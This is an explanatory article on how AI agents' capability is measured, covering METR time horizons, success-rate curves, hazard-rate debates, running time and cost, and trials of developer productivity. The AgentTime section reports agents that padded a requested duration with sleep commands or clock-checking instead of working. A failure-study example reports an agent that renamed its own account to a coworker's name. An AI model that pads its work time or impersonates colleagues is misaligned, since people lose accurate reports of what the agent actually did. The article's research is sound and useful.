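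To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian compared the models on task families left out of the fit. They used 12 scores, which differ in how they penalize errors and weight the tasks. Both of their models beat the shared-slope version on all 12, and the shared-slope version beat METR's original on 11. The improvement comes mainly from AI systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the study gives little reason to revise the latest figures.

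It also does not refute the exponential trend. The success curves are fitted without using release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian describe the exponential growth as an empirical finding that they do not challenge. The flat stretch covers about four doublings, while the full series, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, covers more than 14.

The larger risk lies beyond the longest tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with human time once tasks take people weeks. If the conversion curve has another flat stretch there, time horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the agents. If it gets steeper, time horizons could stall while the agents keep getting better.

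### What the vertical axis measures

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows exponentially in hours. But if all agents share the same slope β, log₂ of the time horizon is α/β, so each doubling adds the same amount to α, and α grows linearly over time. Both descriptions come from the same fits and predict the same successes and failures, so the claim that AI capabilities grow exponentially means little without a specified unit.

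Every scale of capability has this problem. Testers observe which agents solve which tasks, and these results alone don't determine how far apart two agents are. Stretching one end of the scale and adjusting the formula to match gives exactly the same predictions. Gregory Lewis states this conclusion in the title of an August 2026 essay that Nguyen and Fithian cite, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Moore's law and the Keeling Curve, to which people compare METR's chart, don't have this problem because they track physical quantities, the number of transistors on a chip and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air.

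METR measures AI agents in a unit people already understand, the hours a human expert needs to complete a task. Educational researchers have done something similar with the Lexile Framework, which ties pupils' reading ability to an external scale. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks and technical report, but he considers it a flawed premise to rate a task's difficulty by an expert's hours, such as 23 hours 37 minutes for a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies.

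His objection is weaker for this suite than for other kinds of work, because human time predicts the agents' success well overall here. But even within the suite, how fast the time horizon grows depends on how it is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with the baseliners' own reliability, and the resulting horizon doubles more than three times as fast as METR's.

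The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, also uses item-response theory, but it places AI systems on a scale derived entirely from their benchmark results, with no external unit such as hours. This lets Epoch combine many benchmarks, including ones whose tasks nobody has timed. However, a gain of ten points means nothing to someone who doesn't know the index, whereas most people can picture the difference between a two-hour job and a four-hour one.

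METR's chart may be closer to such an index than its labels suggest. Nguyen and Fithian took the ability scores from their own model, which have no natural unit, and rescaled them to match METR's time horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's figures on a logarithmic scale. Their own corrected time horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's straight-line formula ignores the flat stretch, so it may measure general ability on these tasks more accurately than it measures hours. Nguyen and Fithian still consider that measurement valuable, but argue that it should not be called a time horizon if the conversion curve bends.

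They also propose a chart that avoids the conversion. Its vertical axis shows the probability that each new AI system will solve tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where the lines for two lengths run close together, as they do for 4 and 15 minutes, the extra human time makes little difference to the AI's chance of success. But the overall pace of progress is harder to read from seven lines than from one.

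## Success half the time and success nearly always

A developer who gives an agent a task at its 50% horizon can expect it to fail as often as it succeeds. That success rate may be acceptable for a bug fix that an automatic test can check within seconds, but it is far too low for a change to a payment system whose errors might go unnoticed for months. According to METR, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because they have to be done reliably and the results are hard to check.

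METR still uses 50% for its headline figure because it can estimate that point most precisely. The success curve is steepest there, so a small error in the success rate hardly moves the horizon. For the invented agent from the previous section, with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and a slope β of 0.6, measuring 49% instead of 50% changes the horizon by about 5%. Near the top, the curve is almost flat. The same agent succeeds at 99% of 38-second tasks and 98% of 86-second tasks, so a difference of one percentage point there more than doubles the horizon.

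Measuring a 99% horizon would also require a different kind of task suite. METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, while TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails only about three tasks in 300, and it would probably fail none in a set of 30. The tasks must also be almost free of faults. If the scorers wrongly reject correct solutions to 2% of the tasks, no agent can score above 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds in its FAQ that many of these tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time.

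### The 80% horizon

METR reads its 80% horizon off the same fitted curve. The logit at 80% is 1.386, and putting this into the formula for the horizon gives:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.386/β)

With β = 0.6, the factor is 2^(−2.31), or about one fifth, which reduces the 128 minutes to about 26. A steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TH1 as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. But the two grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%. METR therefore expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

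This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. If β stays about the same from model to model, the two horizons have to grow at about the same rate. The shared curve can also lower the 80% horizon when an agent improves. Suppose a new version of the invented agent solves more of the very long tasks and does no worse on the short ones. The fitted curve becomes shallower, and β drops to 0.4. The 50% horizon doubles to 256 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls from 26 minutes to 23. METR acknowledges this problem and describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, meant as a check on the main result.

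The alternative curves in Barry's note for METR mostly lowered recent models' 50% horizons but often raised their 80% horizons. The real gap between the two horizons may therefore be smaller than the published one.

The 80% horizon also depends on whether the 80% is the agent's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length or on a random task of that length. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, a 98% chance on an easier one and a 30% chance on a harder one. Its average over the three is only 69%, so it needs shorter tasks to reach 80% overall. Moss found that the 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten between the two definitions.

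### Half the tasks or half the attempts

Two agents can both succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks but differ in how consistent they are. One solves the same half of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. If their average success rates also match at every other task length, METR's method gives them the same time horizon.

Retries help only the erratic agent. With three attempts per task, it succeeds at least once on 87.5% of tasks, because the chance of three failures in a row is one in eight. The consistent agent stays at 50%, but it succeeds on the same tasks every time, so a developer who knows which tasks those are can rely on it for them.

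METR says real agents are somewhere in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The agent's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The last row of the table assumes an even chance of success on each task with mixed results.

| Agent | Succeeds on one attempt | Succeeds at least once in three | Succeeds three times out of three |
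|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Mixed, like GPT-5 | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The mixed agent would solve only two thirds of these tasks even with unlimited retries and a reliable way to pick out a successful attempt.

### Ord's half-life

METR's curve shows how success falls with task length, but not why. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation in 2025. A long task consists of many steps, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. If the risk of failure is the same for each minute the task would take a human, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's 50% horizon. Ord calls h a half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay.

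Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, even if the two days are equally hard. This is why an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time can't complete a 16-hour task as reliably by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row.

For a required success rate p, the horizon is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the half-life. That is 0.322 × h at 80%, 0.152 × h at 90%, and 0.0145 × h at 99%. An agent with a half-life of 128 minutes has horizons of 41, 19 and just under 2 minutes at those rates.

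Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents reach a given task length with 99% success about four years after they reach it with 50%. With the shorter doubling time of 131 days that METR measured on TH1.1 for models since 2023, the gap would be a little over two years.

The half-life model has one adjustable number and METR's has two. Ord drew his curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that his model fitted about equally well, but he called for a proper statistical comparison. He also noticed that people did not fit the model. The baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting their mistakes. However, METR's human curve also combines people of different ability, which could produce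 the same shape.

### A risk that seems to fall

In survival analysis, the hazard rate is the risk of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. Ord had assumed that it was constant. Hamilton (2026) tested this in January by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−(t/h)^k), where h is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on.

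Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but k did not change with model size. In February, Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his assumption of a constant hazard, because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

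The revision makes agents look better on long tasks and worse on short ones. In this table, three curves have the same 50% horizon of 128 minutes:

| | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 41 minutes | 19 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 19 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1 minute 51 seconds | 7 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Success rate on tasks of 8½ hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |

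METR's data can't show which curve is right at high success rates. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve for 14 models, and each fitted seven of them better. But Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. Hamilton thinks it could take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart.

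The human value of k shows that these curves are a poor guide to very high success rates. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, a person would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second, which can't be right for skilled programmers. The value is probably low partly because the baseliners differed in ability and some gave up.

### Why the curve can't show what happens inside a task

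Ord's revised conclusion has a more basic problem, which he had raised in a 2025 footnote. METR tests agents on different tasks of different lengths, but never on the same task at two lengths. A falling curve therefore reflects both how risk changes during a task and how the tasks differ.

Suppose that the hazard is constant within every task, but half the tasks of each length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The agent's average success rate is then 73% on half-hour tasks, 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, a rate of 73% on half-hour tasks would fall to 53% at one hour, 28% at two hours and 8% at four hours. The average falls more slowly in the mixed set because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, and its remaining successes come from the easy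 ones. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard falls as a task goes on, although it is constant within every task.

Demographers have known about this effect for decades. Zhao (2026) worked out its implications for time horizons in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the example with β = 0.6, METR's curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. A Weibull fit with k below 1 doesn't show which of these is correct either.

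Repeated runs provide the missing information. If the hazard is constant within a task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are just as likely as one successful run of a similar two-hour task, because both require the agent to get through two hours of risk. In the example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 45% of one-hour tasks, which matches its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two successes at one hour are more likely than one at two hours. If the hazard falls, they are less likely.

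Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model for which they clearly showed a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the TH1 data, the results pointed to a rising one. Runs started together can fail together for reasons such as a server fault, but these results held when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. An October preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also points to a rising hazard. In that study, requiring four successes in a row made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

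The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker on TH1.1. Nine of the ten strongest models there showed it in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that baseliners had timed. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from the data. Zhao discloses that AI assistants derived much of the math and wrote the code.

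Even a reliable result would have two possible explanations. The agent's errors may build up as it works, or longer tasks may be harder per minute from the start. To tell these apart, agents would have to attempt the same task repeatedly, cut off at several lengths, and METR's suite does not include such an experiment. Hamilton's curve can still be a fair summary of success rates at different lengths, but it doesn't show that an agent halfway through a task has passed the riskiest part.

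Records of failed runs show more directly what goes wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failures of multi-agent systems. The first fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the failures, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run ended, but in most of these no agent acted on it.

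These figures do not give a hazard rate, because the sample has no successful runs and the figures measure position in the agent's run, not human time. They show that an agent can keep running long after it has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

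## The agent's own running time and cost

A time horizon does not measure how long the agent runs, so anyone who wants to know whether agents are faster or cheaper than people has to measure running time and cost separately. The result depends heavily on what the tester includes in those measurements.

### What counts as running time

In the invented bug example from the first section, the developer needed 4 hours, while the agent ran for 12 minutes per attempt and succeeded in 4 of 10. Suppose the 12 minutes is an average over successful runs, which take 6 minutes, and failed runs, which take 16 because the agent keeps trying things until the harness stops it.

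| What the tester counts | Agent's time | Compared with the developer's 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 6 minutes | 40 times as fast |
| The average of all runs | 12 minutes | 20 times as fast |
| All runs, divided by the number of fixes | 30 minutes | 8 times as fast |

The last row suits someone who runs the attempts one after another and has to wait through the failures. But METR's human times come only from successful attempts, so comparing them with all of the agent's runs counts failures for the agent but not for the humans.

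The developer could also start all ten runs at once and have a working fix after 6 minutes. The runs would still use up to 2 hours of agent time. People can work in parallel too, so comparing ten agents with one developer partly measures team size.

Clock time also depends on how fast the AI company's servers are. Counting tokens avoids this but leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for tests or training jobs. Suppose a task includes a three-hour training job, and the remaining work takes a person an hour and an agent three minutes. The agent does the remaining work twenty times as fast as the person but finishes the whole task only 1.3 times as fast. The person can do something else during the training job, so the tester has to decide whether those three hours count as human time.

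Mistakes also lengthen runs. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Runs can be long even when every decision is simple, as in Vending-Bench, where agents manage a simulated vending business and runs exceed 20 million tokens.

The harness sets a limit that may stop an agent while it is still making progress. In July, METR (2026) acknowledged that its time-horizon method doesn't fully specify how many tokens, experiments or days people and agents may use. This matters little if an agent stops improving long before its bill approaches a person's wage, but an agent still improving at that point would have a longer time horizon with a larger budget.

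### RE-Bench and equal time budgets

In November 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published the first comparison that gave people and agents equal time budgets, using RE-Bench. Its seven environments each contain a machine-learning problem, a working but poor starting solution and a scorer:

- making a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster
- writing fast code for graphics chips to compute running totals
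- repairing a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled
- predicting the best settings for a large training run from small experiments
- building a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations
- training GPT-2 to answer questions by reinforcement learning
- building a harness with which an older model solves programming-contest problems in Rust

On the common scale, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above 0 in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

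| Total time per environment | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents score four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts are narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts score twice as high as the best agent |

The 32-hour budget is the total time across several separate attempts, of which only the best counts. For people, it corresponds to four eight-hour attempts, mostly by different experts.

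The agents led at two hours because they proposed and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people. An expert probably needed much of the two hours to understand unfamiliar code. With longer time limits, the agents gained less from each additional hour.

METR explains this pattern with an "apple-picking" model. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it quickly uses them up, and running it again mostly turns up the same ones. People are slower but keep finding new ones. The model also predicts that an agent will do worse on code that other agents have already improved, whereas earlier work by people should make no difference. The 32-hour result may also be partly because four experts are likely to produce more varied ideas than repeated runs of one model.

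The agents of 2024 used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so the point at which people overtook them is now out of date. Much of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon comes from the RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1. Reports on newer models typically show only whether an agent reaches a score that takes people a certain time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Passing one such threshold doesn't show the budget at which people would overtake the agent.

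### Whether agents use the time they get

Giving an agent eight hours is a fair test of its abilities only if it uses the full eight hours. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents work for as long as they are told, using 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including programming, web research, document editing and automated research. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits and told agents to work for a full period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, and the longest requested period was typically 16 times the shortest. A timer outside the agent's working environment timed the runs.

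The main experiments compared Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each in its own company's coding harness. In separate runs, the agents received the same tasks without a requested duration and had to forecast how long they would take.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in running time when the request was 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
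| Median running time without a request | 13 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Typical error of the forecasts | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.8 | factor of 2.9 |

Fable 5.1 mostly ran for as long as the task needed, rather than for the time requested. It usually ran over the shortest requested times and stopped early on the longest, at a median of about 0.3 times the requested time. On open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, it ran longer when asked to. On one such task, it ran for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to run for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

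The differences come mainly from the models rather than the harnesses. On a subset of 34 tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's, and Astra's running time still followed the requested duration much more closely than Fable's. However, they tried only one wording of the instruction and generally ran each agent once per task and duration.

An agent that ends on time may not have worked the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified 158 of Astra's runs from their transcripts. In 14, the agent appeared to finish and then issued a sleep command, which only lets time pass. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Asked to spend 75 seconds on one multiple-choice question, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the time was up.

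Astra ran about 12 times as long under the longest time request as under the shortest, but its score rose on only 23% of tasks and stayed the same on 64%. The other two agents had similar results. An agent's running time under such an instruction is therefore a poor measure of how much work a task requires, and two agents with the same time budget may do very different amounts of work.

Agents' forecasts of their own running time also can't replace measuring it. Each of the three models had a median forecast of 15 minutes, and most forecasts were too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Astra's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of almost three, even though it could follow a requested duration closely.

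Estimates made after the task were much better, but only because the transcripts contain timestamps and other clues. On a smaller set of 23 tasks, Sol's typical error was 7% with the session intact. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the time cues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of more than five. A language model has no internal clock, so an agent that reports how long it worked is either reading the time from such clues or guessing.

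### Comparing costs instead of hours

If an agent can run ten experiments in an hour or sit idle for most of it, money may be a better common measure than time. In a second July note, METR (2026) describes money as the more natural choice for putting agents and people on the same scale. A dollar budget can include tokens, wages and the computers that run the experiments.

METR proposes measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Unlike the time horizon, this measure also uses the size of each improvement, so testers can detect differences between agents with fewer runs.

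METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had reduced the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two prolific contributors told METR that reducing it by another 1% takes about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and considers the estimate very uncertain.

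METR then made six expensive agent runs, starting from the March 2026 record. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise and disappeared when METR timed the results again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. After spending more than $10,000, METR put the expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. At $150 an hour, $3,000 would pay for 20 hours of human work.

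Experiments, rather than tokens, made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. The agents had constant access to four groups of high-end graphics chips. METR expects a better harness to make the same improvements much cheaper, but not to produce much larger ones. The pattern from RE-Bench, with agents ahead on small budgets and behind on large ones, therefore still held for models from the first half of 2026. METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. NanoGPT may also be an unusually hard test because people had already optimised it heavily.

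The expenditure horizon exists only if people overtake the agent at some budget, because otherwise the two curves never cross. METR thinks that if agents stayed ahead at every budget across all of advanced AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compared the cost of running agents on METR's timed tasks with human wages. For a task as long as an agent's time horizon, Ord divided the cost of an attempt by the time a human takes, which gives dollars per hour of human work. He could not use METR's total spending because METR, when measuring time horizons, runs agents until they stop improving and sometimes far beyond that point. He instead used a METR chart of how the time horizon grows with the amount spent.

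On that chart, a human engineer costs about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, which were at the limit of its ability. An attempt at one of those tasks cost about $525, compared with $180 for the engineer, and half of the attempts failed. METR estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower.

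Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising as time horizons grew. If so, part of METR's trend comes from higher spending, and agents will be able to do long tasks some time before anyone can afford to use them for those tasks. In an essay disputing this, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that models cost more per task because they complete longer tasks. It estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as people at their 50% time horizon, and that this ratio has not risen as models have improved.

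At 3% of the engineer's cost, an attempt at a four-hour task costs about $14, compared with $480 for the engineer. Even if half of the attempts fail, the agent is far cheaper unless someone has to spend an hour checking the result. Ord's evidence for a rising cost is thin because he had only a handful of models, some with uncertain prices. His basic point still applies within a single model, since the model's cost per hour of equivalent human work can be many times higher near the limit of its ability than on easier tasks.

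Total spending on agents can be high even when each task costs little. OpenAI estimated that its median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At the 90th percentile, daily spending was $23,000. The October median is twice the $1,200 cost of an eight-hour day at METR's wage of $150 an hour. These researchers may be running many agents at once or giving them work that nobody would have done by hand, so the bills don't show what the same results would have cost without AI.

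### The Bun port

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, took 11 days and covered 535,496 lines of code. (A port moves a program to another language or platform.) One engineer supervised about 50 agent workflows. The average was almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than any one person could write, but nobody measured how long people would have taken to do the same job.

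The agents' running time can be counted in two ways. It was at most 11 days by the clock, but if all 50 workflows ran the whole time, they used 550 days of agent time in total. The supervising engineer's hours are more relevant than either figure for estimating how much developer time the agents saved.

Estimates of how long a human developer would take are only guesses. A developer who ported 500 lines a day would need about 1,070 working days, or a little over four years. At 100 lines a day, the work would take more than 21 years. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, it would cost about $1.3 million at the faster rate and $6.4 million at the slower one. The agents' estimated advantage therefore varies fivefold with the assumed porting speed, which nobody has tested.

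A fair comparison would need a team that knew Bun as well as the supervising engineer did, since METR's maintainers worked on their own code 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders did. The team would have to start from the same code and tests and meet the same standard for a finished port, including later repairs. Fifty developers would finish sooner than one but spend part of their time coordinating, so it might be fairer to give both sides the same budget. The agents' costs would have to include abandoned runs and the engineer's pay.

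Such a trial would cost more than a million dollars even by the lower guess, and Bun would change while the team worked. A company that already has a finished port has little reason to pay people to make another.

We can't tell from one success how often such projects fail. METR warns that successes are overrepresented in reports of agents' work on difficult optimisation problems, and the same is probably true of large ports. Having agents repeat the whole job several times would at least provide a success rate.

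A cheaper option would be to time developers porting a random sample of Bun's files, which would replace the guessed number of lines per day with a measured one. The estimate would still leave out the time needed to find faults that appear only when all the parts run together. In a program of half a million lines, that could take longer than the porting.

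## How much working time developers save with AI

The engineer who supervised the Bun port had to direct the agents and check their work, and so does a developer who gives an agent a single bug to fix. Even an agent that is fast, cheap and usually right can slow a developer down if checking its result takes nearly as long as doing the task by hand.

### When an attempt is worth checking

Suppose a task takes a developer a time H by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its result takes a time V. The agent succeeds with probability p. When it fails, the developer throws the result away and does the task by hand. The expected working time with the agent is:

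V + (1 − p) · H

This is shorter than H only if p is above V/H.

| | Four-hour task | Half-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand (H) | 240 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Instructing and checking (V) | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Success rate needed to break even | 12.5% | 67% |
| Expected time if the agent succeeds half the time | 150 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Expected time if it succeeds 80% of the time | 78 minutes | 26 minutes |

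Using an agent that succeeds 60% of the time adds an average of 2 minutes to the developer's work on the half-hour task, while using one that succeeds only 20% of the time saves an average of 18 minutes on the four-hour task.

Agents succeed more often on short tasks, but a short task leaves less time to save. The hypothetical agent from the earlier sections, with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, would succeed on 78% of half-hour tasks and 37% of four-hour tasks. Given the checking times in the table, it would save an average of about 3 minutes on a half-hour task and almost an hour on a four-hour task, even though it would fail most of the four-hour tasks.

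A second attempt saves time only if the agent's failures are partly random. If the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on every attempt at the four-hour task, letting it try again after a failure reduces the expected time from 150 to 105 minutes. If an agent that has failed once always fails again, the second attempt raises the expected time to 165 minutes.

The formula can overstate the time saved because it assumes that the developer notices every failure and does something useful while the agent runs. Code that passes its tests may also need more work before a maintainer accepts it, which adds to V. But the formula can understate the time saved when a failed attempt contains a usable part or a hint about where the fault lies.

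H also depends on who the developer is. A job that takes a newcomer four hours might take one of METR's maintainers 48 minutes. If checking the agent's work still took 30 minutes, the agent would have to succeed 62.5% of the time for the maintainer to break even. A maintainer can probably also check the work faster than a newcomer, but has far less time to save.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

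In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of AI tools with 16 developers of this kind, each working on an open-source project they already contributed to (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, they had five years' experience with their project and had made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and 23,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

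Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Because the developers had defined the issues before the toss, splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code with AI could not inflate the results.

The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average. They could use any AI tool or none on 136 of them, and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent. They recorded their own working time, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

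| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| The developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For an issue that takes two hours without AI, the measured slowdown adds 23 minutes, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 24. They misjudged only the effect of AI, since their forecasts of how long each issue would take correlated fairly well with the actual times.

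The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for the difficulty of the issues. In the raw averages, issues with AI took 34% longer, but judging by the developers' forecasts, these issues were also slightly harder. METR later gave the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39%, so the trial is reasonably good evidence that AI slowed the developers down, but the size of the slowdown is very uncertain.

Becker and colleagues studied the screen recordings for 74 issues in detail. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often spent time checking code they then rejected.

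The developers' familiarity with their projects probably contributed to the slowdown, which was larger on issues they knew more about. Developers also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project and did worse in large codebases. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five, including these. They warn against relying on any one of them because the trial was too small to compare subgroups properly.

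Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown in the METR trial. More than half of the developers had never used it before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The choice of projects limits the result more, because they were large and old and had strict reviewers. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers with AI finished a very basic web server 56% faster. The server was new code, and the developers could see the automatic tests it had to pass, so checking took almost no time.

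The trial is also weak evidence about later tools. By METR's estimates, time horizons grew about twelvefold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. An agent that fails less often needs less checking per usable result. Becker and colleagues thought that more reliable AI might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether this had happened. The participants were 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. They submitted more than 800 tasks. On 24 February 2026, METR (2026) published the results and explained why it did not trust them.

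| | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants said in conversations. It considers the trial only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

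The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to work without AI on half their tasks. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten issues that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't speed up the other seven. AI then reduces the total from 20 hours to 17, or by 15%. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the trial finds no effect.

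METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some abandoned tasks after random assignment, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The quality of the work also sometimes differed, for example in how many tests a developer wrote.

Time measurements also became unreliable, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how much time they spent on the first task.

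METR believes these effects probably make its estimates too low, and that the bias will grow as developers expect more from AI, so it decided to change the study design. One option is a shorter, more intensive trial with better pay, so that fewer people drop out or hold tasks back. Another is to give everyone fixed tasks, which prevents developers from choosing their tasks but is less realistic than having them do their own work. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. This would give developers fewer reasons to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

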